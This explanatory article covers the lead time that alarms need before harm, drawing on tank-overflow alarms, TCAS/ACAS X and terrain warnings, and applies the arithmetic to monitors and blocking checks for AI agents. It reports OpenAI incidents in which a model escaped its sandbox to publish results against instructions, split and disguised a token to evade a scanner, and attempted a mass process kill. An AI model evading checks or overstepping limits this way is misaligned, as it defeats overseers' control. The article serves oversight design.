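# How early monitors must flag unsafe AI behaviour to leave time to intervene

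## The time a warning must leave

A runtime monitor is a program or model that watches an AI system while it runs and can raise an alarm or intervene. Similar warning systems are much older than today's AI. Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of a coming collision, and oil depots have alarms that sound when a tank is nearly full. Newer monitors watch self-driving cars and the language models behind chatbots. Many language models now work as agents, which pursue a task through a series of actions with tools such as files, code or email. A step is one action and the result the agent observes, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in a run.

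A monitor should be judged by whether its alarms leave time to intervene, as well as by its accuracy, meaning how much of the dangerous behaviour it catches and how many false alarms it raises (alarms when no harm would have followed). Suppose a monitor correctly detects that an agent is about to email a customer database to a stranger, but the alarm reaches a security officer one second before the email is sent. The database still leaks because the officer has no time to stop the email. How early the alarm must come depends on everything that has to happen after it, and engineers in other industries worked out how to calculate that long before AI agents existed.

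### From the first sign to the harm

The calculation uses a timeline that begins with the first observable sign of danger and ends with the harm that would follow if nobody intervened. Detection latency is the time between that first sign and the monitor's alarm. Response time runs from the alarm until a person or a device starts a corrective action, and it includes noticing the alarm, understanding it and deciding what to do. Recovery time is how long the action then takes to bring the system to a safe state.

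The point of no return is the last moment at which starting the corrective action can still prevent the harm. It is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens then. It comes before the harm by exactly the recovery time, so if a valve takes two minutes to close, an operator who starts closing it one minute before the tank would overflow is too late to prevent the overflow.

The rule follows directly. The corrective action starts one response time after the alarm, and it has to start at least one recovery time before the harm. The gap between alarm and harm, which is the lead time, must therefore hold both. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so a careful operator adds a safety margin:

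lead time ≥ response time + recovery time + safety margin

The right-hand side is the required lead time. A correct alarm that falls short of it is a late alarm.

The rule omits detection latency because lead time starts at the alarm. Detection still takes time, so the first sign of danger must precede the harm by at least the detection latency plus the required lead time. If the sign appears later, a monitor that waits for it will raise the alarm too late, even if it never makes a mistake. The remaining options are to predict the danger before the sign appears, or to make the response or the recovery faster.

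How early a warning must come also depends on what counts as the harm. An agent that overwrites a file does damage at once, but if a backup exists, the loss becomes permanent only when the backup expires, perhaps weeks later, so an alarm the next morning is early enough. An email can't be undone once it is sent. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, classes financial transactions, data deletion and outgoing communications as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. For irreversible actions, the harm occurs when the action is executed, so the rule applies in full.

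### How a process plant sets an alarm

Suppose a tank overflows at 300 cm and its level is rising 2 cm a minute. The operator needs up to 10 minutes to respond to an alarm, the valve takes 2 minutes to close, and the safety margin is 3 minutes, so the required lead time is 15 minutes. The level rises 30 cm in that time, so the alarm should be set at 270 cm. This is the warning threshold, the value of a measured or predicted quantity at which the monitor raises an alarm. The designer calculates it by working backwards from the overflow, using the time needed to respond, regardless of whether 270 cm looks dangerous.

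Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, reverse the calculation. They divide the difference between the hazardous value and the alarm setting by the rate of change to find how much time that setting leaves for a response.

The international standard for such alarms is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Its central quantity is the "allowable response time". The OPC Foundation, an industry body that maintains a data standard for factories, reproduces the definition as the maximum time between the announcement of the alarm and the operator's corrective action. This does not include the time the valve then takes to close. In the example, the allowable response time is 13 minutes, of which the operator is expected to use 10. Guidance from ISA, the automation engineers' society behind the American standard ISA-18.2,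 tells engineers to determine each candidate alarm's setting, the consequence it guards against and the action the operator should take.

HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) shows the method on realistic tanks. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the guidance followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot, where a petrol tank overflowed after a level gauge and then an independent safety switch had failed. (HSE's "response time" runs until the flow has stopped, so it includes what IEC leaves out. Anyone comparing figures between documents has to check where the clock stops.)

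In one of the worked examples, an automatic trip shuts off the flow. HSE allows two minutes from activation to a complete stop, and the trip level is 8 cm below the overfill level. In another example, the company has no automatic trip and relies on its staff. It timed them in emergency exercises, chose a conservative 10 minutes for all its tanks, and so put the last alarm 40 cm below the overfill level. The tanks differ in design, but the liquid rises at about 2.4 metres an hour in both, so nearly all of the difference comes from the time allowed for staff to respond.

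The second company then uses the 10 minutes again to place a first alarm another 40 cm down, because the response to one alarm may fail (somebody closes the wrong valve, say). It sets the normal fill level 40 cm below that, so routine filling stops 1.2 metres short of the overfill level. This leaves about 540 cubic metres of the tank's capacity unused, a fair example of what a company gives up for warning time even when the forecast is easy.

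The hardest number to obtain is how long people take to respond. HSE recommends walking through the task with the operators, but warns that this gives only a minimum time. Real responses can take longer because operators are uncertain, cannot reach a colleague by radio, or have to put on protective equipment first. Some hesitate because they expect criticism for shutting down an operation that turns out to have been fine. HSE also wants the estimate to cover inexperienced operators and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm.

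The required lead time depends on how large a share of late responses whoever runs the plant is prepared to accept. The 2007 edition of HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* quotes a handbook that puts the chance that an operator fails to deal with an alarm at 1 in 10 when 10 minutes are available and at 1 in 100 when 40 are. These figures are order-of-magnitude conventions for risk calculations rather than measurements, but they show that allowing more time reduces the share of late responses.

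A common default is much longer than HSE's 10 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, an engineering users' guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), for a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes of operator response time where a plant counts an alarm as a layer of safety protection. They then simulated three alarms in the design of a chemical plant, and all three left well under 20 minutes. One, on a compressor, sounded at 80°C against a limit of 120°C, but the temperature rose quickly through that gap after a simulated loss of cooling. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the alarms was effective as a safety layer. They timed no operators, so they showed only that the alarms fell short of a guideline, and a well-drilled crew might manage with less time. But when a process moves too fast for its operators, the usual remedy is an automatic device that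 acts before people do, as in HSE's first tank.

### The same sum for an agent

In this invented example, an agent takes one action every 8 seconds. A monitor needs 4 seconds to read a step and raise an alarm. A human reviewer then needs 90 seconds to open the session, understand it and decide, and revoking the agent's access to its tools takes another 20 seconds. The operator adds a margin of 36 seconds, mostly in case the reviewer is busy or unsure. The sign of danger must therefore appear 150 seconds before the harm, which covers 4 seconds of detection latency and 146 seconds of required lead time. That is 18.75 steps, which rounds up to 19.

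Now suppose a good monitor detects a reliable sign four steps, or 32 seconds, before the harm. The alarm goes out 4 seconds later, so when the harm occurs, the reviewer has been reading for 28 seconds and has not yet made a decision. Access ends 82 seconds after the harm.

The corrective action in the example is revoking access. An instruction to stop would work only if the agent obeyed it, and the agent's behaviour is what set off the alarm. HSE similarly says that the means of making a plant safe cannot include the equipment that has failed.

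The number of steps a reviewer needs depends on how fast the agent acts. If a faster version of the agent acts every 2 seconds, the reviewer still needs 150 seconds, which is now 75 steps. A warning time stated in steps therefore means little without the length of a step. The agent is also harder to predict than the tank. Liquid at 270 cm that rises 2 cm a minute will reach 300 cm in 15 minutes unless somebody changes the flow, but no comparable law connects what an agent does now with what it will do 19 steps later.

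### Pausing first and deciding afterwards

The reviewer's 90 seconds are the largest part of the 150, and the operator can remove them from the time the warning must cover by having the monitor halt the agent as soon as it raises the alarm. The reviewer then decides whether the agent may go on. If the halt takes one second, the agent stops 5 seconds after the sign, before its next action is due. A four-step warning, which was far too short for the reviewer, now leaves 27 of its 32 seconds unused. The margin can also be smaller, because the halt doesn't depend on a person who might hesitate.

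The reviewer still spends 90 seconds on each alarm, but the agent now waits during the review. Ten false alarms a day would delay the agent by 15 minutes, which most operators could tolerate. The delay is longer if nobody is on duty, because an agent that pauses at 2 a.m. may sit idle until a reviewer starts work.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system of this type. After a model made for very long tasks repeatedly worked around restrictions during internal use, OpenAI withdrew it and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less. In a replay of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of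 the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report rates or how early the pauses came, so this is evidence that a leading developer finds this kind of monitoring workable, but not much evidence about timing.

Pausing a model cannot undo what it has already done outside its environment. OpenAI had told the same model to post its results from a public programming contest only to an internal chat channel, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, where anyone could read it. The model followed the contest's instructions, broke out of the isolated environment meant to prevent this, and published its results. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record entries cite it. The harm was mild, a useful training trick made public early,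 but the correction came too late to undo it. The model had needed an hour to find the flaw in its environment, so if its attempts were recognisable, a monitor could have given a human reviewer many times the warning they needed.

Some processes can run after the agent stops, such as a script it started on another machine or a job it scheduled for midnight. The recovery time then has to include finding and stopping these processes. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a database can also do damage, by leaving half the records in each place.

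A physical system may not be safe when stopped, or may take a while to stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway faces a new danger. HSE notes that closing a valve on a fuel pipeline too fast can send damaging pressure surges back up the line, so some sites must shut off the flow gradually and allow for the extra time when they set their levels.

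### Checks that hold up the action

A blocking check must finish before the agent carries out its next action, so the harm cannot happen while the check is running. If the check recognises the harmful action when the agent proposes it, no forecast is necessary and a warning of zero steps is enough.

One incident that OpenAI's new monitor missed in the replay shows the appeal of checking each command before it runs. The model's commands were hanging because of stuck processes, and it issued a single command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command happened to time out. The steps before it were ordinary troubleshooting, so a monitor designed to detect a build-up would have found very little. A check before execution would only have had to identify what that command does.

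Waiting for the check slows every step, even when nothing is wrong. With the invented figures above, a 4-second check turns an 8-second step into a 12-second one, so a run of 500 steps takes 100 minutes instead of 67. Operators can reduce the delay by checking only actions they cannot undo. If one step in twenty sends, pays or deletes something, the checks add 100 seconds to the same run.

The method can miss harm that is spread across several actions. OpenAI reports that its model, while working on a problem, tried to recover other systems' private solutions to it. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and had the program join them at run time, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. The scanner was a blocking check and worked as designed,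 but it checked each piece separately. The same thing can happen without evasion. An agent that sends a customer list to an outside address in a hundred short emails may keep each one within the permitted size, and a check that detects the pattern at the sixtieth email protects only forty per cent of the list.

A check can read the whole trajectory before it allows an action, but it then has to judge where a series of acceptable steps is heading, and how early it can do this still matters. Partnership on AI recommends layers of control, some before an action, some during it and some across steps, because no single control catches every failure. The timeline supports that advice, since blocking checks suit irreversible actions that are recognisable on sight, while harm that accumulates needs a monitor that can predict it and trigger a pause.

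### Earlier alarms rest on weaker evidence

Even in a tank, an alarm can be set only so early before normal operation triggers it. If the site in the first example routinely fills to 275 cm, an alarm at 270 cm goes off at every delivery. HSE therefore wants the normal fill level far enough below the first alarm that a surge in the liquid, or its expansion in warm weather, does not trigger it. To avoid false alarms and still leave enough time to respond, the site must either fill the tank less or respond faster.

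The conflict is sharper for agents because the early signs are ambiguous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent opens a file of passwords in 50 of 1,000 runs. In 49 of those 50 it has a good reason, but in the other it sends the passwords to an outside address 20 steps later. An alarm when the agent opens the file leaves 160 seconds, enough for the human reviewer in the earlier example, but 49 out of 50 such alarms are false. An alarm when the agent attaches the file to an outgoing message is almost certainly right but leaves only one step. In between, the evidence gets stronger as the time left to intervene shrinks. A better monitor can recognise the bad run sooner only if something in the trajectory already distinguishes it from the harmless ones.

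The choice between an early and a late threshold depends on the harm each would do. Pausing the AI makes an early threshold less disruptive, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay, provided somebody answers promptly. Emerson, which sells control systems to plants, observes that as alarms become more frequent, operators grow less able to respond correctly and in time. The response time in the rule therefore depends on how often alarms occur. An operator who moves the threshold earlier to gain a minute, and gets five times as many alarms, may find that reviewers now take a minute longer to answer.

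## Collision warnings between aircraft

The designers of the collision warning system on airliners faced the same trade-off between early alarms and reliable ones, but their system has seconds to work with instead of minutes. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision if air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout fail. The type on large airliners, TCAS II, sends a radio query about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their identity and altitude. TCAS II calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before its reply. If another aircraft is converging, TCAS II alerts the pilots and can then instruct them to climb or descend. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, requires it on aircraft with more than 19 seats, according to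 Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

### From distance to time

A gap of 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) lasts 20 seconds if two airliners meet head-on at a combined 900 knots. If one is overtaking the other at 60 knots, the same gap lasts 5 minutes. An alarm at a fixed distance would therefore come too late in one encounter or far too early in the other, so TCAS II uses a threshold in seconds. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, credits the idea to John S. Morrell of the manufacturer Bendix in its introduction to TCAS II version 7.1, the current version. Engineers call the quantity tau:

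tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Tau estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, if they are on a collision course and neither changes speed or direction. TCAS II makes the same calculation vertically, dividing the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. It raises an alert only if the aircraft are converging in both range and altitude, or are already close in one and converging in the other.

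The simple formula fails when aircraft converge slowly. Suppose one airliner drifts towards another at 60 knots and the threshold is 35 seconds. Tau doesn't fall to 35 until they are 0.58 nautical miles apart, and at that distance a slight turn by either pilot could cause a collision in much less than 35 seconds. The designers therefore added a distance term, DMOD. As EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains, TCAS II first reduces the measured distance by DMOD squared divided by that distance, and only then divides by the closing speed:

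modified tau = 3,600 × (distance − DMOD² ÷ distance) ÷ closing speed

The modified tau is zero when the distance equals DMOD, so the alert comes at that distance or earlier, however slow the approach. At cruising altitude, DMOD for an instruction to the pilots is 1.1 nautical miles. In the 60-knot example, the instruction now comes at 1.43 nautical miles instead of 0.58. In a head-on encounter at 900 knots, the extra term changes the timing of the alert by only about half a second.

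### Two levels of alert

TCAS II warns pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory alerts them to another aircraft so they can look for it and prepare to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory is an instruction, such as to climb, descend or level off. The FAA and EUROCONTROL give the same thresholds for both advisories.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory (tau) | Resolution advisory (tau) | DMOD for resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
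|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nmi | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nmi | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nmi | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nmi | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 700 ft |

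Alert thresholds are shorter near the ground, although pilots need at least as much time to react at 2,000 feet as at 30,000. Aircraft routinely fly close together near airports, so longer thresholds there would produce more unnecessary alerts. Around 1970, the FAA and the airlines turned down several collision warning systems because the systems would have raised so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that crews would have stopped trusting them.

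The traffic advisory comes 10 to 15 seconds before the resolution advisory if the encounter develops steadily. It is usually a false alarm, in that no resolution advisory follows. On short- and medium-haul fleets, EUROCONTROL reports a traffic advisory about once every 14 flights and a resolution advisory about once every 3,000, a ratio of about 215 to 1. Airlines could hardly operate if every traffic advisory required a manoeuvre, but the pilot only has to look out of the window, which disrupts the flight very little. If the other aircraft suddenly turns or climbs, TCAS II may have to issue the resolution advisory at once, leaving the pilot no time to prepare.

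### One encounter in numbers

TCAS II chooses an instruction by calculating what would happen if the pilot obeyed it. According to the FAA, the calculation assumes the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. If TCAS II later changes the instruction, the assumed delay falls to 2.5 seconds and the acceleration rises to 0.35 g (EUROCONTROL gives a third of a g), with a target climb or descent rate of up to 2,500 feet a minute.

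Suppose two airliners fly level at 35,000 feet, straight towards each other, at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. One crew receives an instruction to climb, while the other receives none and stays level. If we ignore the small effect of DMOD, the encounter runs as follows.

| Time to closest approach | Distance apart | Event | Height gained |
|---|---|---|---|
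| 48 s | 12 nmi | Traffic advisory | 0 ft |
| 35 s | 8.75 nmi | Instruction to climb | 0 ft |
| 30 s | 7.5 nmi | Pilot starts the climb | 0 ft |
| 26.9 s | 6.7 nmi | Climb reaches 1,500 ft a minute | 39 ft |
| 0 s | 0 nmi | Closest approach | about 710 ft |

TCAS II is designed to achieve 600 feet of separation at this altitude, which takes 25.6 seconds from the start of the climb. Adding the pilot's 5-second response time brings the required lead time to 30.6 seconds, excluding any safety margin, so the 35-second threshold leaves a margin of 4.4 seconds.

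A pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond still gains about 590 feet, and one who takes 20 seconds gains about 340, so a slow response does not necessarily cause a collision. The 600 feet therefore includes part of the safety margin. That margin must also allow for the many transponders that report altitude only in steps of 100 feet, and for the chance that the other aircraft may begin to climb too. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate by radio to send them in opposite directions, and they gain about 1,420 feet of separation in the same 35 seconds.

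The margin disappears nearer the ground, between 1,000 and 2,350 feet. There the instruction comes at 15 seconds, and the same response gains only about 210 feet before closest approach, short of the 300 feet sought. If the two aircraft start at the same height, one pilot's standard climb is not enough, and reaching the target takes a stronger instruction or a manoeuvre by the other aircraft as well. The designers accepted this shorter warning at the altitudes where a longer one would cause the most unnecessary alerts.

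### Alerts in encounters that were safe

Most unnecessary instructions arise because TCAS II projects each aircraft's current motion in a straight line and has no information about what the pilot intends. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute, with clearance to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,400 feet below, the projection puts both aircraft at the same altitude in 34 seconds. If they are also converging horizontally, the climbing crew receives an instruction to level off, although they were about to do so. In EUROCONTROL's radar recordings from Europe, "level off" made up 64% of all first instructions, and more than half of these went to aircraft climbing or descending at over 2,000 feet a minute. Pilots can avoid many unnecessary instructions by climbing or descending more slowly before they reach their assigned altitude.

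The designers also reduced these alerts by delaying them in some encounters. If an aircraft is flying level and another is climbing towards it, the level aircraft's TCAS II uses a vertical threshold of 25 seconds at cruising altitude instead of 35. The ten-second delay gives the pilot of the climbing aircraft time to level off, but it leaves a shorter warning if the climb continues.

Crews landing side by side on parallel approaches occasionally receive instructions they don't need. This happens because of how the designers handled tau, the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. When two aircraft are going to pass each other at a safe distance, their closing speed drops as they draw level, and tau rises again. A sudden turn at that moment would leave no time for an alert, so the designers prevented tau from rising in close encounters. In cases EUROCONTROL describes,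 the aircraft were about 600 feet apart vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, and some crews had to abandon the approach.

TCAS II contains many such rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one can affect both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. This difficulty led researchers to look for another way to set the threshold.

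### A threshold computed from costs

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses actions calculated for each situation instead of a fixed list of warning times. Its designers built a probabilistic model of aircraft movement and sensor error, then assigned penalties to the outcomes they wanted to avoid, chiefly collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer used dynamic programming to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation, working backwards from the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known.

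An example with invented numbers shows how a warning time is determined. The penalty is 1,000,000 points for a collision and 100 points for an instruction to the pilots. Another aircraft is climbing towards the pilots' altitude but will probably level off.

- With 30 seconds left and the climb still continuing, an instruction leaves a collision risk of 5 in 100,000. Its expected cost is 100 + 50 = 150 points. Waiting 5 more seconds gives an even chance that the climb stops and nothing more is necessary. If it doesn't stop, an instruction at that point leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000 and costs 1,100 points. The average cost of waiting is 550 points, so the best action at 30 seconds is to alert.
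- With 35 seconds left, an instruction leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000 and costs 110 points. If the system waits, the climb stops within 5 seconds in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth case the system alerts at 30 seconds, for 150 points. The average cost of waiting is 15 points, so the best action at 35 seconds is to wait.

A fixed threshold of 35 seconds would have alerted the pilots every time, and nine in ten of those alerts would have been unnecessary. The computed policy alerts at 30 seconds. It would alert at 35 if the climb stopped in only two cases out of ten instead of nine, and it would wait until fewer than 30 seconds remained if the penalty for an instruction were 1,000 points instead of 100. The real computation covers many more situations and possible instructions, and the aircraft carries the results in a table. Every second in flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds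 of both aircraft as a set of weighted possibilities and looks up the best action in the table.

The computed warning times are close to the old ones. In a simulation on recorded American radar tracks, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issued alerts on average within 3 seconds of comparable TCAS II alerts. EUROCONTROL notes that ACAS Xa generally alerts earlier in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones.

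### Fewer alerts and fewer simulated collisions

EUROCONTROL compares TCAS II and ACAS Xa by their risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. In simulations, the ratio for TCAS II is 4.9%, so about one in twenty collisions would still happen. For ACAS Xa it is 4.2%, or 3.7% if the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position through a system called ADS-B, an improvement of 16 to 24%. ACAS Xa also reduced the number of resolution advisories over 12 million simulated flight hours from 1,624 to 638, or by about 60%. American studies for the FAA found similar improvements, with a 20% gain in safety and 65% fewer alerts.

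Some of the reduction in alerts comes from better data rather than the new method. EUROCONTROL attributes the near disappearance of one mild type of instruction, which told pilots only to monitor their vertical speed, to the more accurate positions that ADS-B supplies. But ACAS Xa was also safer against aircraft without ADS-B, so better data don't explain all of the improvement.

Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was slightly more effective than the newer ACAS Xa when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to issue a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the instruction, compared with 71 times for TCAS II. ACAS Xa issues fewer alerts because it waits for better evidence, so when a threat does develop, the crew may have less notice that an instruction is coming.

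All these safety figures come from simulation, and it would be hard to replace them with data from real flights. Katz and colleagues put the present rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly roughly 75 million hours a year, which means one collision every eight or nine years, far too few to reveal a 20% improvement within a decade. Airlines also have little experience with ACAS Xa in service. The European Union (2025) changed its rules to allow it as an alternative to TCAS II, and FlightGlobal reported that the change took effect on 10 March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says airlines now fit ACAS Xa when they renew an aircraft's electronics.

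### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an American army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the American accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The jet carried TCAS II, which gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to a presentation to NTSB's board (NTSB, 2026). This is the threshold in the table for aircraft below 1,000 feet, where TCAS II gives no resolution advisories. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the system worked as designed. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

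Twenty seconds is longer than the 15 seconds of warning that TCAS II gives with an instruction at a slightly higher altitude. But the jet's pilots had no instruction. They had to find the helicopter, judge whether it was a danger and choose a manoeuvre themselves, during a landing approach. People need more warning when they have to decide what to do as well as react.

Simulations suggest that newer equipment would have alerted the crews much earlier. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports evidence from Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, that a prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X, would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Blames ‘Systemic Failures’ For Deadly D.C. Collision* reports that a system that also received ADS-B broadcasts could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds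 before it. Both figures are for traffic alerts, not instructions to manoeuvre. Suchy told the investigators that ACAS Xa, like TCAS II, would have given the jet only a traffic alert. Both systems withhold instructions below a set altitude, which he said the FAA would have to lower before the jet could receive one. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a replacement on existing ones.

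### What pilots do with the warning

The design of TCAS II assumes a 5-second pilot response, which EUROCONTROL has tested against radar recordings of real flights. It examined first instructions that lasted at least 8 seconds and required a change of vertical speed, and allowed for the time an aircraft needs to reverse from a descent into a climb. After 8 seconds, pilots were following 55% of the instructions correctly. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction. Not all of these were dangerous, since an excessive climb still separates the aircraft. EUROCONTROL considers pilot response the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs.

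After 12 seconds, 54% of pilots were complying. If slow reactions had been the main problem, more should have been complying by then, so a threshold a few seconds earlier would probably not have changed much. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an opinion article that argues for cockpit displays of ADS-B traffic, suggests other reasons. Pilots may be startled, want to check the danger for themselves, or wait for the controller, whose instructions they normally follow. The same article describes an encounter over Atlanta in the summer of 2026 in which two passenger aircraft came within seconds of colliding and TCAS commands prevented the collision.

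Instructions from a controller that conflicted with TCAS had already caused a near-disaster over Japan in 2001. The crew of a Japan Airlines 747 at first followed the controller, and missed another of the airline's aircraft by metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people.

The following year a Tu-154 airliner and a 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS had instructed the Tu-154's crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend. The 757's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed. At cruising altitude the threshold is 35 seconds, and in the worked example one aircraft added about 710 feet of vertical separation in that time because the other stayed level. If both aircraft descend at the same rate, their vertical separation doesn't increase, however early the warning comes.

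The changes that followed dealt with the response and did not alter the warning times. Version 7.1 of TCAS II can reverse its instructions in more of the encounters in which both aircraft move the same way vertically. The crew that is complying can then receive the opposite instruction, and has 2.5 seconds to react to it. According to the FAA, some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" had increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off" instead. This often requires a larger change than necessary, but pilots are less likely to misunderstand it.

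A more thorough remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, proposes this for all aircraft with TCAS because pilots often don't respond as the system expects. Automating the response would save most of the 5 seconds, and the aircraft would start moving in the direction TCAS had calculated.

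## Aircraft warnings when pilots respond late

Some fighter aircraft already have an automatic response like the one proposed for TCAS, but it is meant to keep them from hitting the ground. In a controlled flight into terrain, the crew fly an airworthy aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, usually because they don't know how close they are. In the 1960s and 1970s, such accidents happened about once a month, and no other kind killed more air travellers. Engineers have since developed three protections. The first measures the height above the ground directly below, the second compares the path ahead with a map, and the third takes over the controls.

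### From looking down to looking ahead

Donald Bateman, an engineer at Honeywell, developed the first ground proximity warning system (GPWS). It measures the aircraft's height with radio waves aimed straight down and sounds an alarm when the aircraft is too low. The FAA required it on large American airliners from 1974. Fatal accidents in which pilots unintentionally flew large passenger aircraft into the ground fell from about 3.5 a year before GPWS to 2 a year in the mid-1970s.

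GPWS gives little warning of steep ground ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 240 knots, 2,000 feet above a plain, towards a mountainside that rises one foot for every four feet of distance. The measured height stays at 2,000 feet until the aircraft passes the foot of the slope, and 20 seconds later it hits the mountain. The system has to detect the danger and the pilots have to respond and recover within those 20 seconds, or within 10 if the slope is twice as steep. A more sensitive alarm would hardly help, because the measured height doesn't change until the aircraft reaches the slope.

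Whether a warning is early enough also depends on the aircraft. In a test after a Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Alaska in 1971, an early device warned a small plane in time to avoid the terrain, but the same warning would have been too late for the 727. In 1995 the GPWS on an American Airlines 757 sounded 13 seconds before the aircraft crashed.

To warn earlier, the system needed data on the terrain ahead. The Soviet Union had made detailed terrain maps of the world, which became available after it broke up in 1991, and Bateman persuaded Honeywell to buy them. The resulting terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS; Honeywell's version is EGPWS) predicts the aircraft's path and checks whether it meets the ground. It gives a caution first, then a warning to pull up if the danger continues. According to the *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) from IATA, the airlines'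 trade association, warnings sound about 60 seconds before impact. An aircraft flying at 240 knots is then 4 nautical miles from the mountain. If the instruction to pull up came 30 seconds after the first alert, the crew would have 30 seconds to check their position and climb gently, and another 30 seconds to climb hard if they had not yet climbed.

The 60 seconds can't apply everywhere, because every landing requires a descent towards the ground. TAWS therefore needs a map of runways as well as mountains, or it would raise an alarm on ordinary approaches. IATA, in guidance written with Honeywell, stresses keeping the terrain, obstacle and runway data up to date. Near a runway, the system must allow low flight and steady descent without raising an alarm, so the time between the first clear sign of danger and the impact can be very short.

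IATA counted 0.24 controlled flights into terrain per million flights in 2008 and 0.02 in 2017. It gives GPWS and TAWS much of the credit for the drop, along with better approach procedures, training and aids on the ground. But 42 of the 47 accidents in that decade were fatal, and they killed 892 people.

### What happened after the alarm

IATA also reviewed 51 accidents and incidents from 2008 to 2017 whose descriptions mentioned a ground warning system. Pilots responded properly in about 39% of them and inadequately in 47% (24 events). In three more, the system gave no warning, and in the remaining four, the aircraft had no system or lacked the latest type. Among the 44 events with a warning, pilots responded inadequately in 55%.

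These are shares of accidents and incidents, not of all warnings. A crew that climbs promptly and lands safely may never appear in such a database, so pilots almost certainly handle warnings better than the review suggests. Because IATA counted late responses and wrong manoeuvres together, the 47% doesn't show how many crews an earlier alarm would have saved.

In one IATA case study, from 2013, a cargo aircraft was descending towards a runway at about 1,500 feet a minute when its warning system announced "sink rate" at about 250 feet. The captain slowed the descent but did not climb away, and about 8 seconds later the aircraft began to hit trees. A terrain alert sounded one second after that. Both pilots died. IATA lists the inadequate response among the probable causes, along with fatigue and outdated warning software, since a newer version would have alerted the crew earlier.

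In the other accident, in 2011, the first alert came 4.1 seconds before impact. The crew responded quickly, beginning to abort the landing about 2 seconds later, but the alert had come too late for the aircraft to recover in the height and time left. Twelve of the 15 people on board died.

Pilots most often took 2 seconds to respond, according to an analysis of recorded EGPWS alerts that the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The analysts measured the time until the aircraft's nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. The most common time was much the same for every type of alert, although they had expected pilots to react sooner to "terrain, pull up". The figure needs some caution because many of the alerts may have occurred in clear daylight, when pilots could see the ground and their procedures didn't require a response. It also doesn't show how many pilots took 10 seconds, and a safe threshold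 has to allow for them.

False alarms add to the delay. In one of the three events without a warning, the pilot was one of several who had been switching off EGPWS at its circuit breaker to stop unnecessary alerts. AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* reports that the American trade association NBAA now considers pilots' responses to warnings a bigger problem in business aviation than missing equipment.

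### A recovery that doesn't wait for the pilot

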